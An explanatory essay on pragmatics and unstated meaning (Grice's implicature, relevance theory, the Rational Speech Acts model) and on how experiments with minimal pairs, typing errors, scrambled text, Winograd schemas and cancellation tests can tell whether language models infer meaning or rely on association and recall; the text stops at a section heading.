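# Whether a language model that infers unstated meaning shows intelligence, and what would count as evidence

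## Unstated meaning and how people recover it

People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and their hearers fill in the rest, mostly without noticing. The philosopher Paul Grice gave an example in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that is still used. A man standing next to a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer literally states only where the garage is, but the driver infers that it sells petrol and is probably open.

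Pragmatics is the study, in linguistics and philosophy, of how people understand unstated meaning. It has a new use now that language models, the programs behind chatbots, respond to what users imply as well as what they type. Some observers take this as a sign of intelligence, while others attribute it to familiarity with an enormous amount of text. Understanding how people infer unstated meaning helps us judge between these views.

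### Four kinds of unstated meaning

Unstated meaning is anything a speaker intends or takes for granted but does not put into words. The kind philosophers have studied most is the *implicature*, which a speaker conveys without stating and the hearer works out from the words and the situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan understands that she is not going, although she does not mention the party.

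Speakers also rely on *unspoken conditions*, which are unmentioned facts that must hold for them to get what they want. A visitor who asks which bus will get her to the museum by four on Monday needs the museum to be open on Mondays. Sometimes a single word shows what a speaker is taking for granted, as "again" does in "Have you cheated again?" The bus question contains no such word, so a hearer will notice the possible problem only by knowing that museums often close on Mondays and thinking of it at the right moment.

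An *incomplete request* is an instruction that several actions would satisfy, only some of which the speaker wants. For example, if someone asks a colleague to shorten a letter, cutting the date and address would satisfy the request, and so would cutting the one paragraph that matters. To decide what to cut, the colleague has to guess what the letter is for.

When a speaker uses the wrong word by mistake, hearers recover the meaning by replacing part of the wording instead of adding to it. The baseball player Yogi Berra once remarked that Texas has a lot of "electrical votes", and hearers understand "electoral". Readers do much the same with a typing error.

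These kinds overlap. The passer-by implies that the garage is open, and the driver can get petrol there only if it is. But a speaker who implies something wants the hearer to recognise it, whereas the visitor may never have thought about closing days. A helpful hearer has to reason from her goal, because there is no hidden message to recover. Grice built his theory for implicatures, and it only partly fits the other kinds.

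### Grice's account

Grice starts by separating what a speaker says from what the speaker means. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and a second speaker answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Saying, in Grice's sense, stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, so the second speaker has *said* about prison only that the friend has not been there. The speaker might have *meant* that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous.

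The hearer can get from one to the other, Grice argues, because conversation is normally a joint effort. His cooperative principle tells speakers to make the contribution that the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it he groups more specific rules, the maxims, in four categories:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
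- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice regarded these as rules of sensible cooperation in general, of which talk is one kind. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and a person baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt.

With the principle in place, the driver can reason his way to the implicature:

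1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that he is being uncooperative, so his remark should bear on the lack of petrol.
3. It bears on that only if he thinks that the garage is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell.
4. He knows that the driver can see this, and he has done nothing to stop the driver from thinking it.
5. So he intends the driver to think it, or is at least willing that he should, and has thereby implied it.

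The reasoning draws on the meaning of the words, the situation, general knowledge (garages sell petrol) and the assumption that both parties have all this available to them. Few people go through these steps consciously, and Grice requires only that it be possible to work out the implicature. A hearer may grasp it immediately, but it counts as a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition.

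Many implicatures arise when a speaker seems to break a maxim. Grice imagines a teacher who recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by writing that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know more than that, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. In another case, two people are planning a holiday, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less than the questioner needs. The speaker probably does not know the town and would rather be vague than make something up.

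Critics have found gaps in this account. The most damaging, judging from the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the same reasoning yields implicatures that nobody draws. A person who says that some athletes smoke usually implies that not all of them do. On Grice's account, this is because a speaker who was in a position to say "all" would have said it. But by the same argument, a speaker who was in a position to say "several" would have said that, and no one takes "some" to rule out "several". The argument looks convincing only because the reader already knows which conclusion is right. So hearers seem to need something besides Grice's reasoning, perhaps knowledge of what people commonly convey by particular phrases. Speakers also do not always cooperate. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery can answer that he took his mother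 to the hospital that day, and so imply a falsehood to a prosecutor who does not trust him at all.

### Cancellation

The passer-by might have added, "but it shuts at six, and it's gone seven." The driver would then no longer expect to buy petrol there, yet the passer-by would not have contradicted himself, because the garage is still round the corner. This is *cancellation*, in which a later remark withdraws or weakens an implicature without contradicting what the speaker literally said. Barb could have cancelled hers by adding that she might be able to leave work early. The situation can also prevent an implicature from arising. If a police officer is asking where thieves might have hidden a van, the sentence about the garage carries no implicature about petrol.

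Entailments behave differently. One sentence entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "There is a garage round the corner" entails that there is a building round the corner, so anyone who adds "but there is no building there" contradicts themselves.

The difference arises because an entailment depends only on the meaning of the words, so nothing the speaker adds can remove it while the original statement stands. An implicature also depends on the assumption that the speaker is observing the cooperative principle, and Grice points out that a speaker can always opt out of that. It usually depends on facts about the situation too. If the assumption or one of those facts is removed, the implicature no longer follows, but the statement remains true. This is also why a false implicature can mislead without being a lie. If Barb does have to work but knows she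 will be at the party anyway, she has misled Alan even though everything she said was true.

The boundary between what a speaker implies and what follows logically from their words is not always clear. Asked whether Tom is 65 or blind, a person who answers that he is 65 arguably implies that he is one or the other, which also follows logically from the answer. Philosophers still argue over such marginal cases. In ordinary cases, cancellation is a good way to check whether a hearer's interpretation depends on the reasons for it. For example, a driver who hears that the garage has shut but still sets off there for petrol has missed that the implication was cancelled.

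### Relevance theory and the speaker's mind

The main rival to Grice's account comes from the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) keeps Grice's idea that a speaker provides evidence of an intention and the hearer infers the intention from it, but replaces the cooperative principle and the maxims with the single notion of relevance.

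In their technical sense, an input is more relevant when a person can draw more worthwhile conclusions from it together with what she already knows, and less relevant when drawing them takes more effort. They imagine Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, ringing her host to ask about dinner. The reply "We are serving meat" would be true and of some use, but Mary would learn more from "We are serving chicken." She would learn exactly the same from "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46" as from the plain statement about chicken, but she would have to do some arithmetic, so that reply is less relevant.

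Anyone who speaks is asking for attention, so the hearer may presume that the remark is worth the effort and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to make. Wilson and Sperber derive from this a procedure in which the hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that satisfies his expectations of relevance.

In an example from Wilson and Sperber, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and she answers, "No, he forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects this to explain why John hasn't paid, so he takes "bank" to mean a financial institution rather than a river bank. People who forget to go to the bank may have no money to hand over. He also infers that she means a bank for private customers, because forgetting to visit the World Bank would explain nothing. He assumes that John would have gone there to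 withdraw money, not to rob it, and that a cash machine would have worked as well. Mary's words don't specify any of this. Grice used his maxims mainly to explain implicatures, while Wilson and Sperber find the same sort of inference in what looks like the plain content of a sentence.

Their theory has some experimental support. They cite a study in which researchers asked strangers in public places for the time. People rounded the answer or gave it to the minute depending on subtle clues about why the questioner needed it. The standard objection is that the theory can't predict a particular implicature because nobody can measure effort and benefit on a common scale. That seems fair, though it applies less to comparative predictions like the one about the time.

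The two accounts differ on how hearers reason about the speaker's mind. Nearly every step in Grice's account refers to what the speaker thinks, what he knows the hearer can see, or what he intends. Wilson and Sperber doubt that hearers recover meaning by general reasoning about beliefs and desires. They argue that a person acting in a given situation can reasonably intend only a few things, but a speaker could mean almost anything. And two-year-olds take part in conversation even though they fail standard tests of whether they grasp that someone else holds a false belief. Wilson and Sperber therefore propose a specialised mental shortcut for communication. They still class it under *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, because it produces a hypothesis about what the speaker meant.

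According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Grice answered doubts of this kind by stressing that he was giving a rational explanation of conversation, not a record of mental processes. On that reading, the two accounts conflict less than they appear to, since a shortcut could produce the conclusions that Grice's argument justifies. The philosopher Bart Geurts goes further and rewrites Grice's steps in terms of what a speaker is publicly committed to, without mentioning beliefs. Whether the maxims still hold when restated this way is an open question.

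Studies of people have not settled whether inferring unstated meaning depends on theory of mind either. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, introduce a collection of studies in which the link between pragmatic ability and theory of mind varies with the task, age group and method of measurement. For metaphor, the link is present in middle childhood but fades towards the age of ten. It would therefore be premature to require a machine to show a theory of mind before crediting it with working out an implicature.

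### Language models

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to make what the writer actually wrote more probable. They then train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and on ratings of its answers, so that it carries out requests instead of just continuing the text. The text in the first stage is full of people interpreting one another. In novels, one character drops a hint and another takes offence. On internet forums, somebody asks a muddled question and the first reply answers the question they should have asked. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, argues that models therefore capture patterns of language *use*, which lets them make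 up for much of the context they lack. He denies that this amounts to understanding, because a model can only relate text to other text, while a person also has the situation to which the text belongs. These examples of interpretation in the training text make a model's success harder to interpret, because the model could have learned from them how to work out what people mean, or only which replies tend to follow which remarks.

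Whether a model infers unstated meaning is therefore a separate question from whether such inference is enough for intelligence. A model infers if it combines the words with the context, so that its interpretation changes when the relevant context does. Experiments can go a long way towards showing whether a model does this. The second question also depends on what one takes intelligence to be.

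## How inference differs from association and recall

Suppose a user types "I need to fix my bake, it has a flat tyre" and a chatbot explains how to mend a bicycle puncture. That is the help the user wanted, and the model could have arrived at it in three ways.

*Inference* means combining the words with the context, so that the interpretation changes when the relevant context does. A model that inferred the meaning would have treated "bake" as a possible slip for several similar words, and chosen "bike" because bikes have tyres. *Association* means producing an interpretation because certain words usually go with it, regardless of the rest of the context. "Flat tyre" often appears near advice on punctures, so those two words alone might have triggered the advice. *Recall* means producing an interpretation because the same or nearly the same item appeared in training. Perhaps somebody posted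 this sentence on a cycling forum, with the same typing error, and another member replied with instructions.

Nobody can tell from a reply alone whether it came from inference, association or recall. The same problem arises with people. The driver in Grice's example might head for a garage whenever he hears of one, without inferring that it is open. Telling him that the garage is closed would cancel the implicature and show whether he does this. A tester can vary what a chatbot reads in the same way.

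### Five tests

For a language model, the most informative variation is to change a relevant fact. If the user writes "it squeals when I stop" instead of mentioning the tyre, a model that infers should talk about brakes. Two prompts that differ in one relevant fact form a *minimal pair*, and a reliable difference between the answers must come from that fact. A model that gave puncture advice whenever the prompt contained "fix my bake" would fail, and so would one that repeated the forum post. A model could still pass by association, because the word "squeals" is itself associated with brakes. A stricter version mentions the flat tyre but makes clear that it is no longer the problem: "I need to fix my bake. I've mended the flat tyre, but now it won't stop."

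Adding or changing an irrelevant fact, such as that it is Tuesday or that the user's sister noticed the problem, should not change the model's advice. If it does, something other than the relevant facts is affecting the advice. Unchanged advice rules out only this kind of distraction, because a model that ignored the context entirely would also give the same advice each time.

A tester can also remove the utterance, or the part of it that needs interpreting. Given "I need to fix my ___, it has a flat tyre", a model will probably still guess "bike", so its success with the full sentence doesn't show that it used the letters b-a-k-e. Researchers who study implicature use the same control when they leave out Barb's reply and ask whether she is going to the party. If a model does no better with the utterance than without it, there is no evidence that it interpreted the utterance. If it does better,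 the utterance contributed something, though perhaps only by association.

Ruling out recall requires new material that the model cannot have memorised, such as text written after its training ended or objects that the tester has made up. The model could still rely on associations between familiar words in that material. It is also hard to rule out that the model saw a nearly identical item in training when the test uses a common topic such as flat tyres, which thousands of people have written about.

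Finally, the tester should repeat the question. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, and some variation remains even when researchers turn the randomness off. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions twice, setting each model to always choose the most probable next word, and 7.5% of the answers still differed the second time. If a model's answer changes once between the two versions of a minimal pair, the change may therefore be luck. Repetition rules that out, but it doesn't show why an answer is stable, because a memorised reply may be as stable as a reasoned one. Repeating the question in different words is a stricter test, since it also shows whether the model depends on a particular phrasing.

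### The noisy-channel rule

Damaged text is a good place to apply these tests, because there is a formula for how the words and the context should combine. It treats what arrives as an intended message that has passed through a channel which sometimes garbles it. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, recount, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM began correcting spelling this way at about the same time, around 1990. The rule is:

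P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

The term on the left is the probability that the writer intended a certain word, given what she typed. P(intended), the *prior*, is the probability that she intended that word before the reader considers what she typed. P(received | intended), the *likelihood*, is the probability that someone who meant that word would type the one the reader received. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate word, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%.

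In this example, "I need to fix my bake" appears without the flat tyre, and the only words the writer could have meant are "brake", "bike" and "bake". The numbers below are invented, and the error rates are much higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Intended word | Prior | Chance of typing "bake" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.00796 | 50% |
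| bike | 60% | 0.01 | 0.00600 | 38% |
| bake | 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.00190 | 12% |

"Brake" ends up more probable than "bike", despite its lower prior, because leaving out an "r" is the more common mistake in this example. The literal reading has a prior of one in 500 but still ends up with a 12% probability because it requires no error.

Now the user adds, "it has a flat tyre." The priors change to 95% for "bike", 4.9% for "brake" and 0.1% for "bake", while the typing chances stay the same. The products are 0.0095, 0.00098 and 0.00095, so the probability of "bike" rises to about 83%.

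An interpreter that used only common misspellings would still prefer "brake" to "bike" by two to one, because a flat tyre has no effect on how often people leave out an "r". Changing the fact about the tyre therefore reveals that it relies on misspellings. An interpreter that used only the priors would choose "bike" in both cases, and would still choose it if the user had typed "brake" perfectly. Changing or removing the typed word reveals that it relies on priors.

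A real example from Jurafsky and Martin works the same way. They first score possible corrections of the typing error "acress" using each word's frequency in a large body of text and records of which slips typists make. "Across" narrowly beats "actress", by 2.8 to 2.7. But the writer was describing a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". Adding only the neighbouring words "versatile" and "whose" makes "actress" about 200 times as probable as "across". This corrector passes a test of changing the relevant context, even though its only information about context is counts of word pairs.

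People seem to follow something close to the rule. In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, Qian and Levy (2026) asked about 220 English speakers to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer might have meant "gifts" instead of "gift", or "is" instead of "are". A separate group rated how likely someone would be to say each corrected version. A mathematical model that combined these ratings with the chances of different errors matched people's corrections better than a model using either alone. The corrections also reflected that writing "are" for "is" is a more common mistake than dropping the "s" from "gifts", even though it changes more letters.

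*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) extends the rule from words to the messages a person might intend, using priors and error rates for that particular person. For example, a reader who knew that the writer ran a bakery would give "bake" a much higher prior. Repairing typing errors this way is closer to inferring other kinds of unstated meaning, where the hearer also has to weigh the words against what the speaker is likely to want.

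A reader who relies on strong priors will correct things that were not mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin note that simple spelling correctors tend to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested models on sentences like "The cocktail blended the bartender." When the models also had to do arithmetic, some became more likely to answer as if the bartender had done the blending. That would be a sensible guess about what a careless writer meant, but it is wrong when the question is about what the sentence states.

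### Scrambled and misspelled prompts

Language models turned out to be surprisingly good at reading damaged text, given how they take text in. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or common fragments of words, and a scrambled word breaks into fragments that bear little relation to the original. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues jumbled all the letters of each word in news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", and asked models to restore the sentences. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, removed 95% of the damage, measured by the number of single-letter changes needed to recover the original. Other models coped when the first and last letters stayed in place but did much worse when all the letters were jumbled.

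The design addressed two of the alternatives to inference. The news items dated from March to August 2023, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised them. Cao and colleagues also asked questions about scrambled passages and compared the scores with those for passages in which random letters had replaced the real ones. Like removing the utterance, the random version shows how many questions a model can answer without reading the passage. After adjusting for that baseline, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit of a clean passage when the passage was scrambled.

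In *Mind Scramble* (2024), Yu, Mao and colleagues found that how well language models handle scrambled text depends heavily on the task. On school mathematics problems, jumbling all the letters in each word cut the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 97% to 51%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 92% to 83%. The losses were far smaller on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GPT-4o even averaged one percentage point higher over eleven ways of scrambling letters, words or sentences than it did on clean text. *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text*, from the same year, made the more sweeping claim that models "do not care about corruptions" as long as the meaning is the same.

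Yu and colleagues take this improvement as a warning that the models reach their answers differently from human readers. An improvement of one point is too small to support that conclusion, but the contrast between the tasks is large and easy to explain. A model may need only a few recognisable words to answer a yes-or-no question, and guesses will often be right. Nearly every word matters in a mathematics problem, so the score better indicates whether the model has recovered the text.

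Recovering scrambled words, even perfectly, may require very little inference. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted the English words that become indistinguishable from another word when their middle letters are shuffled, as "form" and "from" do. Of nearly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, only 1,372 did. Shuffling all the letters raised the share to just 1.3%. A program could recover every other word without context by looking up its letters in a word list.

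For the ambiguous words, Sperduti and Moreo hid the scrambled word and had BERT, an early language model from Google, choose between the candidates using only the rest of the sentence. It chose correctly about 97% of the time. The letters alone therefore identify almost every word, and the context alone identifies almost all the others. Because a reader seldom has to combine the two, unscrambling is weak evidence of inference. "I need to fix my bake" is a better test because neither the letters nor the context is enough alone.

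In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity that scrambled and intact words produced in three Llama models. How badly a word was scrambled strongly affected how well the models recovered it, but blanking out the rest of the sentence had almost no effect. They conclude that models rely on the form of the word, while people turn to context when the form is too damaged. But all their test words had at least ten letters. Hardly anything except "relationship" could produce "relatinioshp", so the context had little to add. The same result would be stronger evidence if it held for short words that have several others with similar spellings.

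Typing errors are a more realistic test than scrambling. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found only a few studies of how they affect large language models, all of which reported some loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues have since measured the loss using five open models and six sets of questions. Realistic typing errors lowered scores by about 3% on average. Accuracy barely changed until roughly 12% of the words contained an error, then dropped. With an error in every word, the models lost 30 to 40 percentage points on a mathematics test. Errors did more harm when several fell in the same word than when they were spread across different words, since a word with several errors may be impossible to work out from context. Giving a model time to reason before answering recovered nearly all the loss.

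Failed recall could explain part of such a loss. A model that had memorised a well-known test might answer correctly only when it recognised the question, and typing errors could prevent recognition. Hu and colleagues therefore included two newer sets of problems modelled on the well-known one. The errors lowered scores on those too, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

Hu and colleagues also compared slips onto a neighbouring key with random letter substitutions. Under the noisy-channel rule, someone who knows how people type should find the neighbouring-key slips easier to undo. The models did cope better with them, but only by about half a percentage point. The researchers suggest that this has more to do with which letter combinations occur in English than with any knowledge of keyboards. The best predictor of the harm overall was how many of the question's original tokens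 survived.

Japanese typing offers a cleaner case of a likely error. Typists usually enter words by sound and then choose the written form from a list, so it is easy to pick a different word with the same pronunciation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), these errors lowered average accuracy by only 0.004, from 0.609, while replacing characters with unrelated ones lowered it substantially. Models sometimes answered correctly even though the wrong word had changed the meaning of the question. They may have treated it as a probable slip and recovered the right word, or they may not have needed the word, in which case deleting it would have done equally little harm.

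A score can also change for reasons unrelated to reading. Researchers added typing errors to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and gave the tasks to two of Anthropic's Claude models. As the error rate rose to 16%, the accuracy of the larger model, Opus, fell by 9%, but that of the smaller one, Haiku, rose by 22%. Haiku's accuracy rose because the researchers' grading program checked only the last piece of code in each answer. Haiku often wrote several pieces in response to clean prompts, and typing errors made it more likely to write just one. Once the researchers graded every piece, the improvement disappeared. They had first guessed that messy text made Haiku try harder, as hard-to-read fonts are thought to do for students, but its answers were getting shorter.

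### Winograd schemas

Even an intact sentence can depend on knowledge it doesn't state. In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern built a test of this, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and that word determines which of two things a pronoun refers to. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the best-known example: "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small." Here "it" is the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes it the trophy. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container to fit.

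The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the purpose of the Winograd schema challenge in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). The Turing test relies on judges, who try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, and even simple chatbots had fooled them. Winograd schemas instead have definite answers, and their inventors meant them to be "Google-proof", so that a program could not solve them by searching for words that occur together.

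For a while, Winograd schemas seemed hard for computers. The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, when guessing would get about 50%. But OpenAI's GPT-3 reached nearly 90% in 2020, and by the end of 2021 the best models scored about 97% on one widely used set of schemas, roughly as well as people.

Mitchell did not think these models had acquired common sense, because word correlations were enough to solve many of the sentences. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster," the pronoun refers to the sports car. With "slower," it refers to the mail truck. A model that links sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness will get both right without using the meaning of "passed," so this minimal pair does not rule out association. If the vehicles are swapped, as in "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster," the same correlation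 leads to the wrong vehicle.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to close such loopholes in 2019 with WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences. They paid online workers to write the sentences in pairs, then used a fairly simple AI method to discard any that were too easy to solve statistically. Models that had matched people on the original schemas scored much lower on the new ones, but within two years the best model scored about 90%, compared with 94% for people.

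That score was less impressive than it looked. The filter could miss correlations that a much larger model would pick up. It also judged sentences one at a time, so it sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. This matters because a program that always chooses the first noun will get about half the individual sentences right, but never both sentences in a pair. Mitchell reports that when a later study used only complete pairs and required both answers to be correct, models did much worse than people.

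*WinoWhat* (2025) raised another question about what these scores mean by rephrasing WinoGrande sentences so that the gap came at the end. Every model in the study scored lower on the new versions, whatever kind of common sense they required. The study also checked whether the models did better on sentences that appeared in training data, and concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the drop. Awkward phrasing may explain some of the drop, but a model that had worked out who did what should not depend so much on the position of the gap.

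Porada asks whether such tests measure the ability they are meant to. If they do, a model that does well on one test of resolving pronouns should do well on others. He finds that models that succeed on Winograd-style sentences do not always succeed on pronouns in ordinary text. He also tested whether models judge events consistently when a general term is replaced by a more specific one, and some rated a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. Association would produce this kind of error, because people rarely write about dentists breathing. Today's models are far larger and may well not make the same mistake, but they have also had more opportunity to learn the Winograd sentences themselves, so a high score on the old sets is no longer good evidence either way.

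### Whether the difference is one of degree

A serious objection to separating inference from association, as the definitions do, is that inference is just association that takes in enough of the context. Choosing "bike" because of the flat tyre depends on a learned association between tyres and bikes, and the corrector that picks "actress" uses only word counts. People may do something similar. When Qian and Levy replaced their participants' ratings with probabilities from GPT-2, an early language model, their main findings still held, so the expectations that guide human corrections resemble statistics a program can extract from text. Recall has no sharp boundary either, since nobody has settled how similar two items must be to count as nearly the same.

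This is probably right about how inference is built, but the distinction is still useful. The tests measure how far an answer depends on the relevant facts, and that can also be a matter of degree. In the worked example, the flat tyre should raise the probability of "bike" from 38% to 83%. An interpreter that raised it only to 50% would be giving the tyre too little weight. One that raised it just as much on learning that it was Tuesday would be responding to an irrelevant fact. The selectivity score uses the same idea, comparing how often a model acts on an unspoken condition when the condition applies and when it doesn't.

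The difference also matters in practice, because a narrow association fails in unusual cases. Suppose a user writes, "I need to fix my bake, the middle has sunk." A model that has only learned to replace "bake" with "bike" or "brake" will suggest a repair shop, whereas one that uses the whole message will suggest baking the cake for longer next time.

No list of such tests can be complete. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation, and it would pass every test. But a real model has limited storage, and the number of possible messages grows very quickly with their length. Each new combination of facts that a model handles correctly makes it less likely that the model is relying on stored replies or a few fixed associations.

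## Whether models grasp what a speaker implies

For typing errors, the noisy-channel rule sets out how much weight a reader should give to the words and to the context. The Rational Speech Acts model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, provides a similar calculation for implicatures. It shares Grice's assumption that hearers work out why the speaker chose those words over others, but it also calculates how confident they should be and predicts which facts should change their confidence. Testers can then vary those facts.

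### The Rational Speech Acts model

Suppose a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam. The hearer knows that at least one did, and beforehand thinks it equally likely that all passed or that only some did. The teacher could have said either "some" or "all". The model builds up the hearer's reasoning in three stages:

1. A *literal listener* knows only what the words mean. "All" leaves him one possibility. "Some" literally means "at least one", which is true either way, so he gives each possibility 50%.
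2. The *speaker* chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth. If only some students passed, "all" would be false, so she always says "some". If all of them passed, "all" would make him 100% sure of the truth and "some" only 50%, so she says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three.
3. A *pragmatic listener* hears "some" and reasons back to the exam results. He multiplies the prior for each possibility by the chance that the speaker would then have said "some".

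| What happened | Prior | Chance of saying "some" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only some passed | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| All passed | 50% | 1/3 | 0.17 | 25% |

The hearer is now 75% sure that not everyone passed, although the word "some" doesn't rule out that everyone did. This figure assumes a rationality of 1, where rationality is the power to which the speaker raises the literal listener's probabilities before comparing them. The higher it is, the more strongly she prefers the more informative word. The hearer's confidence rises to 83% with a rationality of 2 and to 94% with a rationality of 4.

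The result also depends on what else the speaker could have said. If "some but not all" were just as easy to say as "some", the implicature would disappear. A teacher who knew that only some students had failed would often have used the longer phrase, so plain "some" would leave the hearer only 50% sure that not all had failed. The usual remedy is to penalize longer phrases. But someone still has to supply the right list of alternatives, and critics found the same gap in Grice's account.

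Two of the model's predictions are useful for testing. The first is that the inference from "some" to "not all" depends on what the hearer already believes. If the exam was so easy that the hearer was already 90% sure that everyone had passed, "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 10% to 25%. The second is that the inference depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked only half the papers cannot say "all" even if every one of those passed, so her "some" implies nothing about the rest.

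Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the second prediction in *Entertain, then Cancel*, using scenarios in which the speaker either had or had not checked every case. A panel of trained annotators judged 24 of them, and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and fine whenever she had not. Most models barely distinguished the two. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the difference was 4 percentage points. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it was 84 points after brief reasoning and 63 after long reasoning. The researchers used GPT-6 as an extra rater rather than a test subject, and it gave the intended answer in all 20 scenarios it labelled. This was not a clean test, because the researchers reviewed its labels, but there are still few results for models released in autumn 2026.

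### Early tests

In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no, such as "I wore gloves" in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Most models trained only to predict text did little better than guessing, while models also trained on examples of instructions with suitable responses did much better. According to figures Kou and colleagues reprint, people averaged 86% accuracy and GPT-4 reached 82%, or 86.5% when its prompt included worked examples of the reasoning.

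Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on seven tasks, including irony, jokes and indirect requests. Each wrong option represented a particular kind of mistake, so the researchers could compare errors as well as scores. When the largest models answered incorrectly, they mostly chose the literal meaning, as people did, over options that were merely related to the story. A model that relied on loose word association should have chosen those related options more often.

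### ImplicatureX

Cancelling an implicature, as when the garage turns out to be shut, can show whether an interpretation depends on the reasons for it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a test called ImplicatureX around this idea. In one example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels the implicature by adding that Cai must have got round to it by now.

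ImplicatureX has 271 such items from four sources, and professional linguists checked that the implicatures were plausible and that the added remarks cancelled them. The test has three measures:

- **Recognition:** the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" when asked about the implied belief.
- **Cancellation:** its probability for "True" falls once it reads the cancelling remark.
- **Belief update:** it does both for the same item.

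Ninety people also rated how likely each implied belief was, from one to seven, with or without the cancelling remark. The table gives the best score among the largest recent models, one from each family, followed by the score for people.

| Source of the items | Items | Recognition: model / people | Belief update: model / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone calls | 46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
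| Newspaper articles | 31 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Invented dialogues | 144 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.90 |
| Natural telephone dialogues | 50 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.72 |

Models therefore did about as well as people on the newspaper items and much worse on natural dialogue. Some of that shortfall may come from the dialogue items themselves. In one call, a speaker says that they live close to the golf course, and the implied belief is that they go golfing near their home, which a reader could reasonably doubt. People's scores also fell on the dialogue items, and people had an easier standard to meet. Models had to call an implicature true, while people counted as recognising it if they rated it above their own average, and half the items they rated included a cancelling remark.

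The score for belief update is low mostly because the model failed to recognise the implicature. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B reasoned before answering, it recognised 21 of the 50 natural implicatures and correctly lowered its confidence in 20 of those cases. People recognised 39 and correctly lowered their confidence in 36 of those.

Much of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen on cancellation probably comes from how the researchers measured it. On natural dialogue, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.36 even when it reasoned first, against 0.84 for Qwen. The researchers could not read GPT-5.4's probabilities directly, so they estimated them from ten answers per item. If all ten were "False" before the cancelling remark, the estimate could not fall any further. Even flat denials of the implicature raised its score only to 0.50, which also points to a measurement problem.

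### What models answer without the conversation

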